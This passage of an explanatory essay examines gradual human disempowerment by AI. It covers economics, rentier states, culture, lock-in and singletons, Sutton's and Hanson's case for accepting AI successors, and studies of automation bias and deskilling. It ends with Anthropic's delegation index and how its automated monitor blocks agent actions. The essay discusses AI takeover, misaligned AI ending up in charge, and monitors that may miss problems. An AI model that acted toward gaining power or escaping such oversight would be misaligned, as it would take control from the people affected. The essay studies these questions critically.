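where A is productivity, K is capital, L is labour and α, which is less than 1, measures how much of production does not depend on the fixed resource. The exponent α − 1 is negative, so every additional machine lowers the wage. The fall ends only when building more machines no longer pays, and nothing in the model ensures that this happens before the wage drops below what a person needs to live on.

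Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, because AI would also help people find more energy and use land better. He calculates that even if it did not, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise. That would benefit workers who own land, but tenants would pay higher rent.

### What states need from their people

States have so far needed their citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical work that links this need to the growth of schooling and political rights. A government that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had to give people something in return. They mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed two generations later. Dictators have also needed people willing to carry out their orders, and police officers sometimes refuse.

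AI could remove each of these dependencies. If AI companies produced most of the wealth, they would also pay most of the tax. Autonomous weapons and surveillance systems would not refuse orders out of sympathy with protesters, and could make it much easier to stop a protest before it started. Software would replace officials who now use their judgement when a rule produces an absurd result. Laws might become so complicated that nobody could follow them without AI help. All of this could happen without a leader setting out to seize power, though it would help a leader who did.

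Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that it would become easier for governments to take rights away, but a government also needs a reason to do it. Many politicians believe in elections, and most would face rivals eager to defend elections. The argument is stronger over several generations, because at least one government in that time is likely to be tempted to take rights away.

### Lessons from oil states

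Some governments already get most of their money from sources such as oil rather than from their people's work. Political scientists call these countries "rentier states". The theory is that people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government, and that rulers with oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, applies this theory to governments that would live on AI profits. It recommends that governments pass a "token tax", levied on the chunks of text that AI models process, while they still have an incentive to look after citizens.

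Research on oil states gives this theory only partial support. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were more likely to be authoritarian, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. He found some evidence for the tax explanation, but also for the simpler one that oil money pays for security forces.

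Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries differ in too many other ways for such comparisons to prove much. A badly governed country may be authoritarian and may also rely on oil because it never developed other industries. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make those countries less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hold back democracy only in the 1970s, when many governments took over revenue that had gone to foreign companies.

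If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the profits from AI. A state that owned the AI systems might become as independent of its citizens as one that owns the oil wells. If the profits went to private companies, perhaps in another country, the government would still be short of money, and the concern would be the companies instead of the state.

The comparison with oil states is probably too pessimistic about established democracies, since Norway was one when it found oil and has remained one. But it also understates the risk, because every oil state still needs people to work as soldiers, police and clerks. Citizens of the richest Gulf monarchies live well with little say over who governs them, which shows that relative disempowerment can be comfortable.

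### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture (beliefs, customs, values and art) as a collection of ideas that people carry. A good recipe or a fair way of settling disputes spreads because it helps the people who adopt it. Harmful ideas spread too, but a community that adopts a ruinous one tends to collapse, and the idea usually disappears with it. AI systems could be the first non-human carriers of ideas. They already write, recommend and converse, and if they also became much of the audience, an idea could spread regardless of its effect on people.

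One example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

Sydney did little harm, and developers now adjust their models to keep them from behaving like it, so people could still get rid of a pattern they disliked. People may find it harder to reject things they enjoy, such as an AI companion with endless patience, or political stories that an AI has tested on millions of readers. Societies took decades to learn to cope with spam and social media addiction, and AI could produce new hazards faster than people learn to recognise them.

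A culture can also thrive while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools than ever for making and sharing their art but little influence in the countries around them.

The cultural part of the argument is the hardest to assess. Wages and tax revenue can be counted, but there is no agreed measure of whether a culture serves its members. Kulveit and colleagues admit that culture shapes the preferences people would use to judge it. If people in 2060 are happy to spend most of their time with AI companions, it will be hard to tell whether they have lost something or changed their minds.

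### Why redistribution might not be enough

The obvious remedy for lost wages is for the state to tax the winners and share out the money, which it could easily afford to do. In the example where labour income falls to 30, a tax of just over 3% on the other 970 would bring workers' income back to 60. Korinek also thinks a small share of the extra output could leave everybody better off, although he expects political obstacles.

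Kulveit and colleagues argue that government payments would solve the economic problem by making people depend even more on the state, just as it has less reason to listen to them. A government that lives on its workers' taxes needs them to be productive and reasonably cooperative. Once they live on its payments, the government no longer needs this from them. A strike would not hurt the government, which could ruin them by stopping the payments.

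Alaska has experienced this on a small scale. It has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor, who faced a large budget deficit, vetoed about half of it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. In 2018 Alaskans elected a new governor who promised full payments, but the legislature has kept them below what the old formula would give in most years. The cut was only an annoyance for most Alaskans because few of them live on the dividend, but it would have been a disaster for people with no other income.

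Other remedies could backfire in a similar way. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, officials gain power over what everyone reads. If voters get more direct control over the state, so does anyone who can manipulate public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which used its profits for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking.

However, governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising, and public opinion turned against smoking. Connections between the economy, the state and culture can spread corrections as well as faults, so the argument shows that a correction might fail, but not how often. Still, studying all three together is better than studying jobs or elections alone, as even the critical *Why do we need social singularity?* accepts.

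### Could people keep influence by owning capital or voting?

Unlike the horses that engines replaced, people can own property and vote, which gives them two possible sources of influence that do not depend on work.

If everybody held an equal stake in the companies that earn the 970, people would become much richer despite losing most of their wages. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. But few people own much capital now, so someone would have to distribute it before the companies' owners became too powerful to be made to share.

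People may also find it difficult to keep their stake in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that English aristocrats owned most of the country's land when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Fast growth favours whoever reinvests the most. Suppose capital earns 20% a year. A family that lives on a quarter of its returns sees its fortune grow 16-fold in 20 years, while a fund that reinvests everything grows 38-fold. The family is much richer, but its wealth relative to the fund's has fallen by more than half. If markets move too fast for people to follow, the family will probably also let an AI system manage its money. And property is only worth something while courts and police protect it, so owners need the state's support too.

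The vote might therefore matter more, but people could keep it and find that it changed less and less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. This is more plausible than a fictional story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which robots become legal persons and outnumber human voters, because legislators could refuse to give robots the vote.

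Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, thinks people would lose political control as governments lost expertise, like a grid operator whose engineers have retired, until nobody could challenge the AI's recommendations. Sahoo estimates that this would take 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. These figures come from Sahoo's own simulation and depend on its assumptions, so they are no guide to how quickly a real government would change.

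Pensioners are a good counterexample to the idea that states look after only those they need. They do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old and would resist if the government stopped paying pensions. In a fully automated country, nobody would have that leverage. Still, pensioners show that votes can protect people long after they stop working, at least while others still work.

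People can rely on something without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. A city cannot survive without its water company, but its council can replace the directors because other people know how to run a waterworks. Voters could control an AI-run state in a similar way if they could find out what the AI systems were doing and had people or other AI systems to replace them.

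## Could the loss be permanent, and would it be a catastrophe?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also treats disempowerment as permanent if people have lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and have no realistic way to restore it. Delegation alone does not meet this test, as the water company example shows, and evidence that people have lost influence does not by itself show that they can't get it back.

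### Lost skills and costly dependence

In the 2000s the United States wanted to refurbish some old nuclear warheads and found that it could no longer make one of the materials inside them, code-named Fogbank. Most of the people who knew how to make it had retired, and they had left few records. Engineers needed years and tens of millions of dollars to produce it again. Their first batches failed because they lacked an impurity that the old process had left in and that nobody had known was essential.

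The engineers succeeded because they had money, trained colleagues in related fields and no opponent. People who had forgotten how to run a power grid could probably relearn it too, perhaps with AI teachers. But they would need the AI to run the grid in the meantime, and they would have trouble checking whether it was teaching them correctly.

Dependence can also outlast the reasons for it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences cites railway gauges, where an early decision can bind a whole industry. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory sped up the move to a single standard. Most southern railways still kept a wider gauge until 1886, when workers shifted one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days.

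A country can stop its trains for two days, but it cannot go without food and power while it replaces the systems that deliver them. It could build the replacements alongside the old systems and switch over one region at a time, if it were willing to pay. Suppose this would cost 2% of national income each year for ten years, and each year of delay added another percentage point. Every government would be tempted to leave the job to the next one, and after twenty years the cost would be 22%. This is a good reason to expect delay, but the loss would be permanent only if something also prevented people who were determined to pay from making the change.

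### Why did earlier regimes end?

Many rulers have intended their regimes to last forever. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) discusses what stopped them and whether it would also stop an institution run by AGI. The paper assumes that AI can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

| Cause of collapse or change | Example | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
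| **Succession** | Stalin's successors relaxed his rule | AI officials do not age, and an institution can keep copies of them |
| **Revolt** | Soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds in 1917 | Obedient machines would not change sides |
| **Defeat** | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | It could help one power become so dominant that no rival army remained |
| **Economic failure** | Soviet officials lost faith as the West grew richer | It could do the work, and a world government would have no richer neighbours |

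The evidence is mixed on how much succession changes dictatorships. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. That would mean most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing.

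Revolts succeed when soldiers and police join in or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to beat them. Replacing soldiers and police with obedient machines would remove the first possibility, but a regime would still have to spot rebels before they became dangerous. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which an AI system as capable as a person watches each citizen around the clock. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, this surveillance would cost $88,000 per person per year, or $700 trillion for the whole world, about seven times annual world output.

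However, the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A 300-fold fall would cut the bill to about $2.3 trillion, close to what governments spent on their armed forces in 2022, while a 6-fold fall would leave it at $117 trillion. The bill could also be much lower because Finnveden and colleagues think a regime might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or escaping into space.

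### One power at the top

Foreign armies and richer neighbours are harder to remove, because a regime would need to have no independent neighbours. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else.

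Bostrom sees large advantages in a good singleton. It could end arms races and the kind of competition that pushes firms to drop human review. But if it goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. When one country is badly run today, others can overtake or invade it, its people can leave, and foreign ideas and inventions can reach it. None of this would help under a bad singleton, because there would be no independent outsiders left.

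Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, and points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international organisations. But the United Nations is a long way from a world government, and Bostrom notes that cryptography could make some centralised singletons harder to establish. If a singleton did form, he thinks good enough surveillance and mind control might keep it stable for ever.

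### How could a goal last for a million years?

Even a world government without enemies could drift away from its founders' aims. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to prevent that drift too. To do so, an institution would have to store its goal without errors, get AI systems to follow it faithfully, and defend itself.

Storing the goal is the easy part. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1% chance of being wrong at a particular point. With three copies and a majority vote, the result is wrong only if at least two copies fail. If p is the chance that one copy fails and the failures are independent, then

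chance of a wrong result = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.03%

With five copies it falls to about 0.001%. Computers can repair the faulty copy after each vote, so errors don't accumulate, and copies on different continents would survive a local disaster.

A written goal still needs someone to interpret it. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about embryo research. But an institution could store a whole AI mind that had discussed thousands of cases with the founders, then start a fresh copy whenever a new dilemma arose.

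It is less clear that AI systems would stay faithful to the goal while they learned about a changing world, because new experiences might alter what they valued. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting the systems often, having less experienced copies supervise the others, and having many copies vote on difficult questions. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could ban it. In the extreme, the institution could stop all philosophy and new technology.

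Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth, accepts stagnation and lasts for millions of years, though they say they cannot rule out every source of drift. Their argument also assumes that people have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. If people never learn, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge. That would also disempower people, but the argument about carefully preserved goals would no longer show that the new order was stable.

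Whether anyone would build such an institution is a separate question from whether it is feasible. One argument is that even a small yearly chance adds up: a 0.1% chance each year of entering a permanently stable state becomes a 63% chance over 1,000 years and more than 99% over 5,000. But the yearly chance may not stay the same, and the stable state could be a good one. An institution could, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, resist every source of change except democratic votes, and that kind of lock-in would protect people's agency.

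Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing technical argument but only briefly discusses how likely lock-in is.

### Could competition make the loss permanent?

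Scenarios driven by competition usually have no singleton. Nobody founded the production web in Critch's story, and it has no original purpose to preserve. It could still displace people permanently, roughly as farmers displaced hunter-gatherers.

Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses the spread of farming. Early farming brought more infectious disease and slavery, and probably almost nobody wanted a world covered in farms, but many people's sensible local decisions produced one. Going back soon became impractical. Farmland feeds far more people than the same area of wild land, so a tribe that gave up farming would have faced neighbours who greatly outnumbered it.

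Farming societies have changed enormously since then, so competition did not lock in any particular set of values, but it did keep hunter-gatherers from regaining their place. An economy run by AI systems could likewise change its aims every decade without people ever being able to regain a role in it. Finnveden and colleagues mention a more distant possibility, in which independent groups settle space in different directions and make global coordination permanently impossible.

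People might still have better chances among rivals than under a singleton, because one rival could remain a working democracy or benefit from helping them. Hunter-gatherers had no such ally, but they also could not vote in farming societies.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička thinks they probably would not, at least not quietly. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment and another by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses build up until society collapses. In his view, both describe only feedback that makes the situation worse, as when an industry buys favourable laws and gets richer. They leave out feedback that corrects it, as when an angry public elects a government to break the industry up.

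He gives several reasons to expect the second kind. People act on what they believe, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that makes it fail. If the public blames AI for lay-offs, it may turn against AI whatever the real cause was. Such beliefs can grow into organised movements. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled, so they may be better placed to organise than the Luddites.

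Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls its economy and its AI companies. Within each country, he imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", who are attached to AI companions or earn their living from the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who feel that they are losing their freedom and fight to get it back.

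The conflict could come before advanced AI does, at what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", the point when people's expectations about the technology become powerful enough to redirect its development. If many people believe a forecast of disempowerment, they might then prevent it from coming true.

But Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI also weakens resistance. Strikes work when employers need the strikers. Hollywood writers won limits on AI while studios still needed them to make good programmes. The Luddites had much less leverage. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines spread anyway. The Swing rioters did better. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the riots Jedlička cites, found that threshing machines were slow to return, partly because many farmers had gained little from them. Resistance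 seems to work best when the other side needs the protesters or has little to lose by giving in. Neither condition would hold for a very profitable AI system that no longer needed workers.

People would therefore have to act early. Jedlička's point about expectations supports his argument, because people who respond to a forecast still have jobs and votes to bargain with. Comfort weakens his argument, because the Luddites were poor and often hungry, whereas people in a rich, automated economy might see little reason to revolt until they no longer could.

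He concedes that a failed uprising could strengthen the people in power, and that disempowerment could advance for a long time before unrest broke out. He also warns against survivorship bias, because societies have often corrected their mistakes but have never faced something more intelligent than they are. His examples show that resistance is possible, but they don't establish how often it succeeds. They are good evidence against a smooth, worldwide slide into disempowerment, but much weaker evidence that people could recover afterwards, because most of his mechanisms require people who can still strike, vote or break machines.

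### Would a comfortable loss still be a catastrophe?

Permanently losing influence could be an existential catastrophe even if people lived long, healthy and entertaining lives. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which means comparing the future with what people could have achieved rather than with how they live now. Similarly, a gifted child whose guardians kept her comfortable for her whole life but never let her choose anything would lose a great deal without ever being in pain.

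Extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation would destroy humanity's potential. So would an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Competition could produce a dystopia that nobody wants. A tyrant or a few people could force one on the rest. There could also be a dystopia that most people want, and a population content with its AI companions might be an example.

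However, a comfortable life has some value, so permanent disempowerment does not automatically meet Ord's description. A well-meaning superintelligent machine could give people excellent lives and do wonderful things with the future. The worry is that nobody could correct it if it was wrong. A government that had locked in the prevailing values of 1700 would have locked in slavery, and people today presumably have moral blind spots too.

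Whether the loss would be an existential catastrophe also depends on how the term is defined. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether to define it as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, meaning the average value of the possible futures, weighted by probability. Suppose a good future had been certain before people lost power, but they now had a one in ten chance of recovering it, and the future would be worthless if they didn't. One could argue that humanity's potential had survived, because a good future was still possible, but 90% of the expected value would be gone.

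Some people would object to weighing future value at all. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt to argue that people who permanently lose access to politics lose part of what makes them human. Arendt was writing about concentration camps, so her argument does not transfer easily to a comfortable life. But it explains why someone might refuse to trade the vote even for a guaranteed income and perfect health.

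### Should people accept AI successors?

Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes passages in which Ord says that his term "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people create, and Bostrom says he sees no reason why the boundaries of a species should determine what is valuable. On either view, a future controlled by AI systems might not be a catastrophe if they were the right kind of beings and did something worthwhile with it.

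Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), is much more welcoming. In *The future of AI*, he describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, to be embraced "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He opposes centralised control based on fear and prefers decentralised cooperation, both among people and among AI systems. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, a report on one of his talks, he also believes it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

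*The Bitter Lesson and the Era of Experience*, a summary of a podcast interview with Sutton, gives his reasons for expecting succession. In his view, humanity has no unified way to stop AI development, researchers will eventually understand intelligence, and somebody will probably build superintelligence. The most intelligent systems will then gain influence over time. Sutton sees this as part of a transition from life that copies itself to intelligence that designs its successors, which may include AI-augmented humans.

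Even if succession is inevitable, that is not a reason to welcome it. Death is inevitable, and most people still try to postpone it. Succession may also be avoidable, because governments could restrict the supply of specialised chips, as Aguirre proposes. Another interview with Sutton, Faggella's *Richard Sutton*, is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place", which is true if control means steering all of history. But people can lose the ability to remove a government or appeal against an eviction, and many have.

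Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reaches a more qualified version of Sutton's conclusion. He argues that much of the fear of AI is really fear of a future whose inhabitants have different values. People's distant biological descendants would probably have strange values too, and he sees AI systems that grow out of human culture as another kind of descendant. Preventing such changes permanently might take a world government able to forbid them, and Hanson has warned against creating one.

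He does not dismiss the risks. He has proposed insurance for workers in case machines take most jobs, and extra legal liability for developers whose AI gets out of control. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), software copies of human brains run the economy, while ordinary humans retire and live off their investments. Humans would then be relatively disempowered but comfortable, as long as the software copies continued to respect their property.

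Sutton's and Hanson's arguments are strongest for AI systems that have experiences and care about things people could recognise as worthwhile. They give little reassurance if the successor is an unfeeling network of companies that uses up the world's farmland to make more machine parts. Nobody knows how to tell these cases apart with confidence, which is a reason to wait, since people could hand over power later but might never be able to take it back. Sutton could answer that waiting also does harm if people can already wrong the AI systems they control. Finnveden and colleagues see a similar problem in their own proposals. Constantly resetting and testing AI systems might keep an institution stable for millions of years, but they acknowledge that doing some of this to human minds would be seriously unethical, and that it could be a moral catastrophe if the AI systems' interests matter too.

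## Is human influence over decisions already shrinking?

If people lose influence gradually, some of the loss might already be measurable. No study has tried to measure the influence of humanity as a whole, but researchers have looked at smaller changes that ought to come early, such as people letting a chatbot make personal judgements for them, doctors getting worse at working without AI, reviewers missing an AI system's mistakes, and companies handing more of their work to AI.

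### Handing judgement to a chatbot

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. For example, someone might ask a chatbot about a building project that would clear a forest. The chatbot could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into giving wildlife less weight than they think it deserves, or write a public comment for them that misstates their opinion.

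A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the study mostly measures the potential for these things to happen. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in each of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The severe forms of the other two problems were rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software development,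 which made up about 40% of all use.

Evidence of actual harm was rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and later regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

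Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, although it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't be the whole explanation. But the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations with feedback, 400 are complaints about plain failures and 30 are disempowering. If better models cut the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the disempowering share rises from 3% to 4.3%, although there are still 30 such conversations.

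Users gave conversations a thumbs up more often than average when the potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe, and also when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Training a chatbot purely on user approval might therefore make the problem worse. Anthropic's own training may not have this effect. Sharma and colleagues used a model that scores answers during Anthropic's training to choose the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the others.

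The study by Sharma and colleagues doesn't measure agency in the sense of a practical ability to set goals and change things. A man who sends his girlfriend a message written by a chatbot can still write his own. The researchers define disempowerment by outcomes, not capacities, and say that losing a skill isn't disempowering in itself, since few people with GPS miss being able to navigate by the stars. They also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether anyone became less able to make decisions over several months. Some users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, but about a quarter of the heavily reliant users had lost or rejected other support, so their dependence may be a result of their troubles rather than the cause.

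### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

Losing a skill can still reduce people's agency if they need it to check or replace the AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 doctors in Poland, comparing their unaided work before and after their clinics started using AI routinely. The share of unaided colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education site, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger.

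The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Hurried doctors might miss more growths even if AI hasn't weakened their skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

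A newer trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
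|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse once it was gone. The Polish study estimated that exposure to AI multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 0.69. In Norway, the 95% confidence intervals for the change from before AI to after it were 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced doctors and 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced ones. Both intervals lie above 0.69, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely there.

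Both results could still be right. In an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, AI mostly helped doctors find small adenomas, many of them 5 mm or less. If the Norwegian doctors had stopped noticing the smallest growths, their trial would have missed it. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, that training with AI improved doctors' later work, but they studied only six.

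### Can people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Human review protects agency only if reviewers notice when something is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. One of its examples is an experiment with 2,784 online workers, described in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). Participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. In fact, the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors.

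Half the participants had to type in the right number whenever they rejected the AI's. This group missed more errors, which suggests that people check less carefully when finding a mistake means extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), though that difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People who liked AI missed more errors than people who were sceptical of it.

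The kind of error mattered far more than any of this. Participants caught 82% of typos, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. This is worrying for human review, because a capable AI system would presumably make few typos. However, the rules may just have been hard, and since every participant saw the AI's suggestions, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

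Online workers also have little reason to care about a company's emissions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies without automation bias involved experts doing work that resembled their real jobs.

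Professionals can make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. The doctors with access kept control of the diagnosis but were much less accurate than the model alone. Written cases are tidier than real patients, but if hospitals saw the same pattern in practice, they would have a defensible medical reason to stop giving the doctor the final say.

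### Helping one person at another's expense

Studies of users can't detect a loss of influence among people who don't use the AI. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager whose scheduling assistant keeps booking the best meeting rooms. This delights the manager but makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work.

They tested the idea in a simulation with three characters on a grid: a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that can move boxes. The assistant learned to increase the user's "empowerment", which is a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens next. In formal terms it is the mutual information between a series of actions and the state of the world afterwards:

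E = I(actions; later state)

Suppose the bystander is equally likely to step in any of four directions, and each step leads to a different square. Her empowerment is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the amount of information her choice gives about where she ends up. If the assistant clears the user's path by pushing boxes onto two of those squares, two of her four moves leave her standing still, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If the assistant blocks all four squares, her empowerment falls to zero. Yang and colleagues say the assistant disempowers the bystander if her empowerment over the whole episode is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random.

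The assistant disempowered the bystander in between 27% and 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions. This was a side effect, because the assistant's goal took no account of the bystander's options. The percentages don't estimate how often AI assistants disempower people in real life. The definition counts any loss, however small, and the bystander follows a fixed policy, so she can't learn to avoid the assistant or complain to the user's boss. The rate also varied widely with the assistant's goal, even in identical grids, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage. Designers may therefore be able to avoid much of the problem.

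### How much work does an AI company delegate?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI that "leads", one step below full autonomy, does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

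凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anthropic therefore relied on Claude to assess Claude's own role in the work, and nobody outside the company has checked the result.

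Even if the figure is accurate, it measures delegation, not lost control. Suppose two AI companies both score 26%. At the first, researchers send back a fifth of the AI's results, can explain why, and could finish the work themselves if they had to. At the second, they approve everything, and nobody remembers how the training code works. The second company has lost much of its agency, but the index is the same for both. Still, delegation rose from almost nothing to a quarter of the work in six months, at least in a company with unusually skilled staff and every reason to try its own product. That speed makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption look doubtful for AI research, though it is weak evidence about hospitals or ministries.

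Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. Humans also read other transcripts, because researchers supervise their own agents. The published figures don't show whether the monitor blocked so few actions because the agents behave well or because it misses problems.

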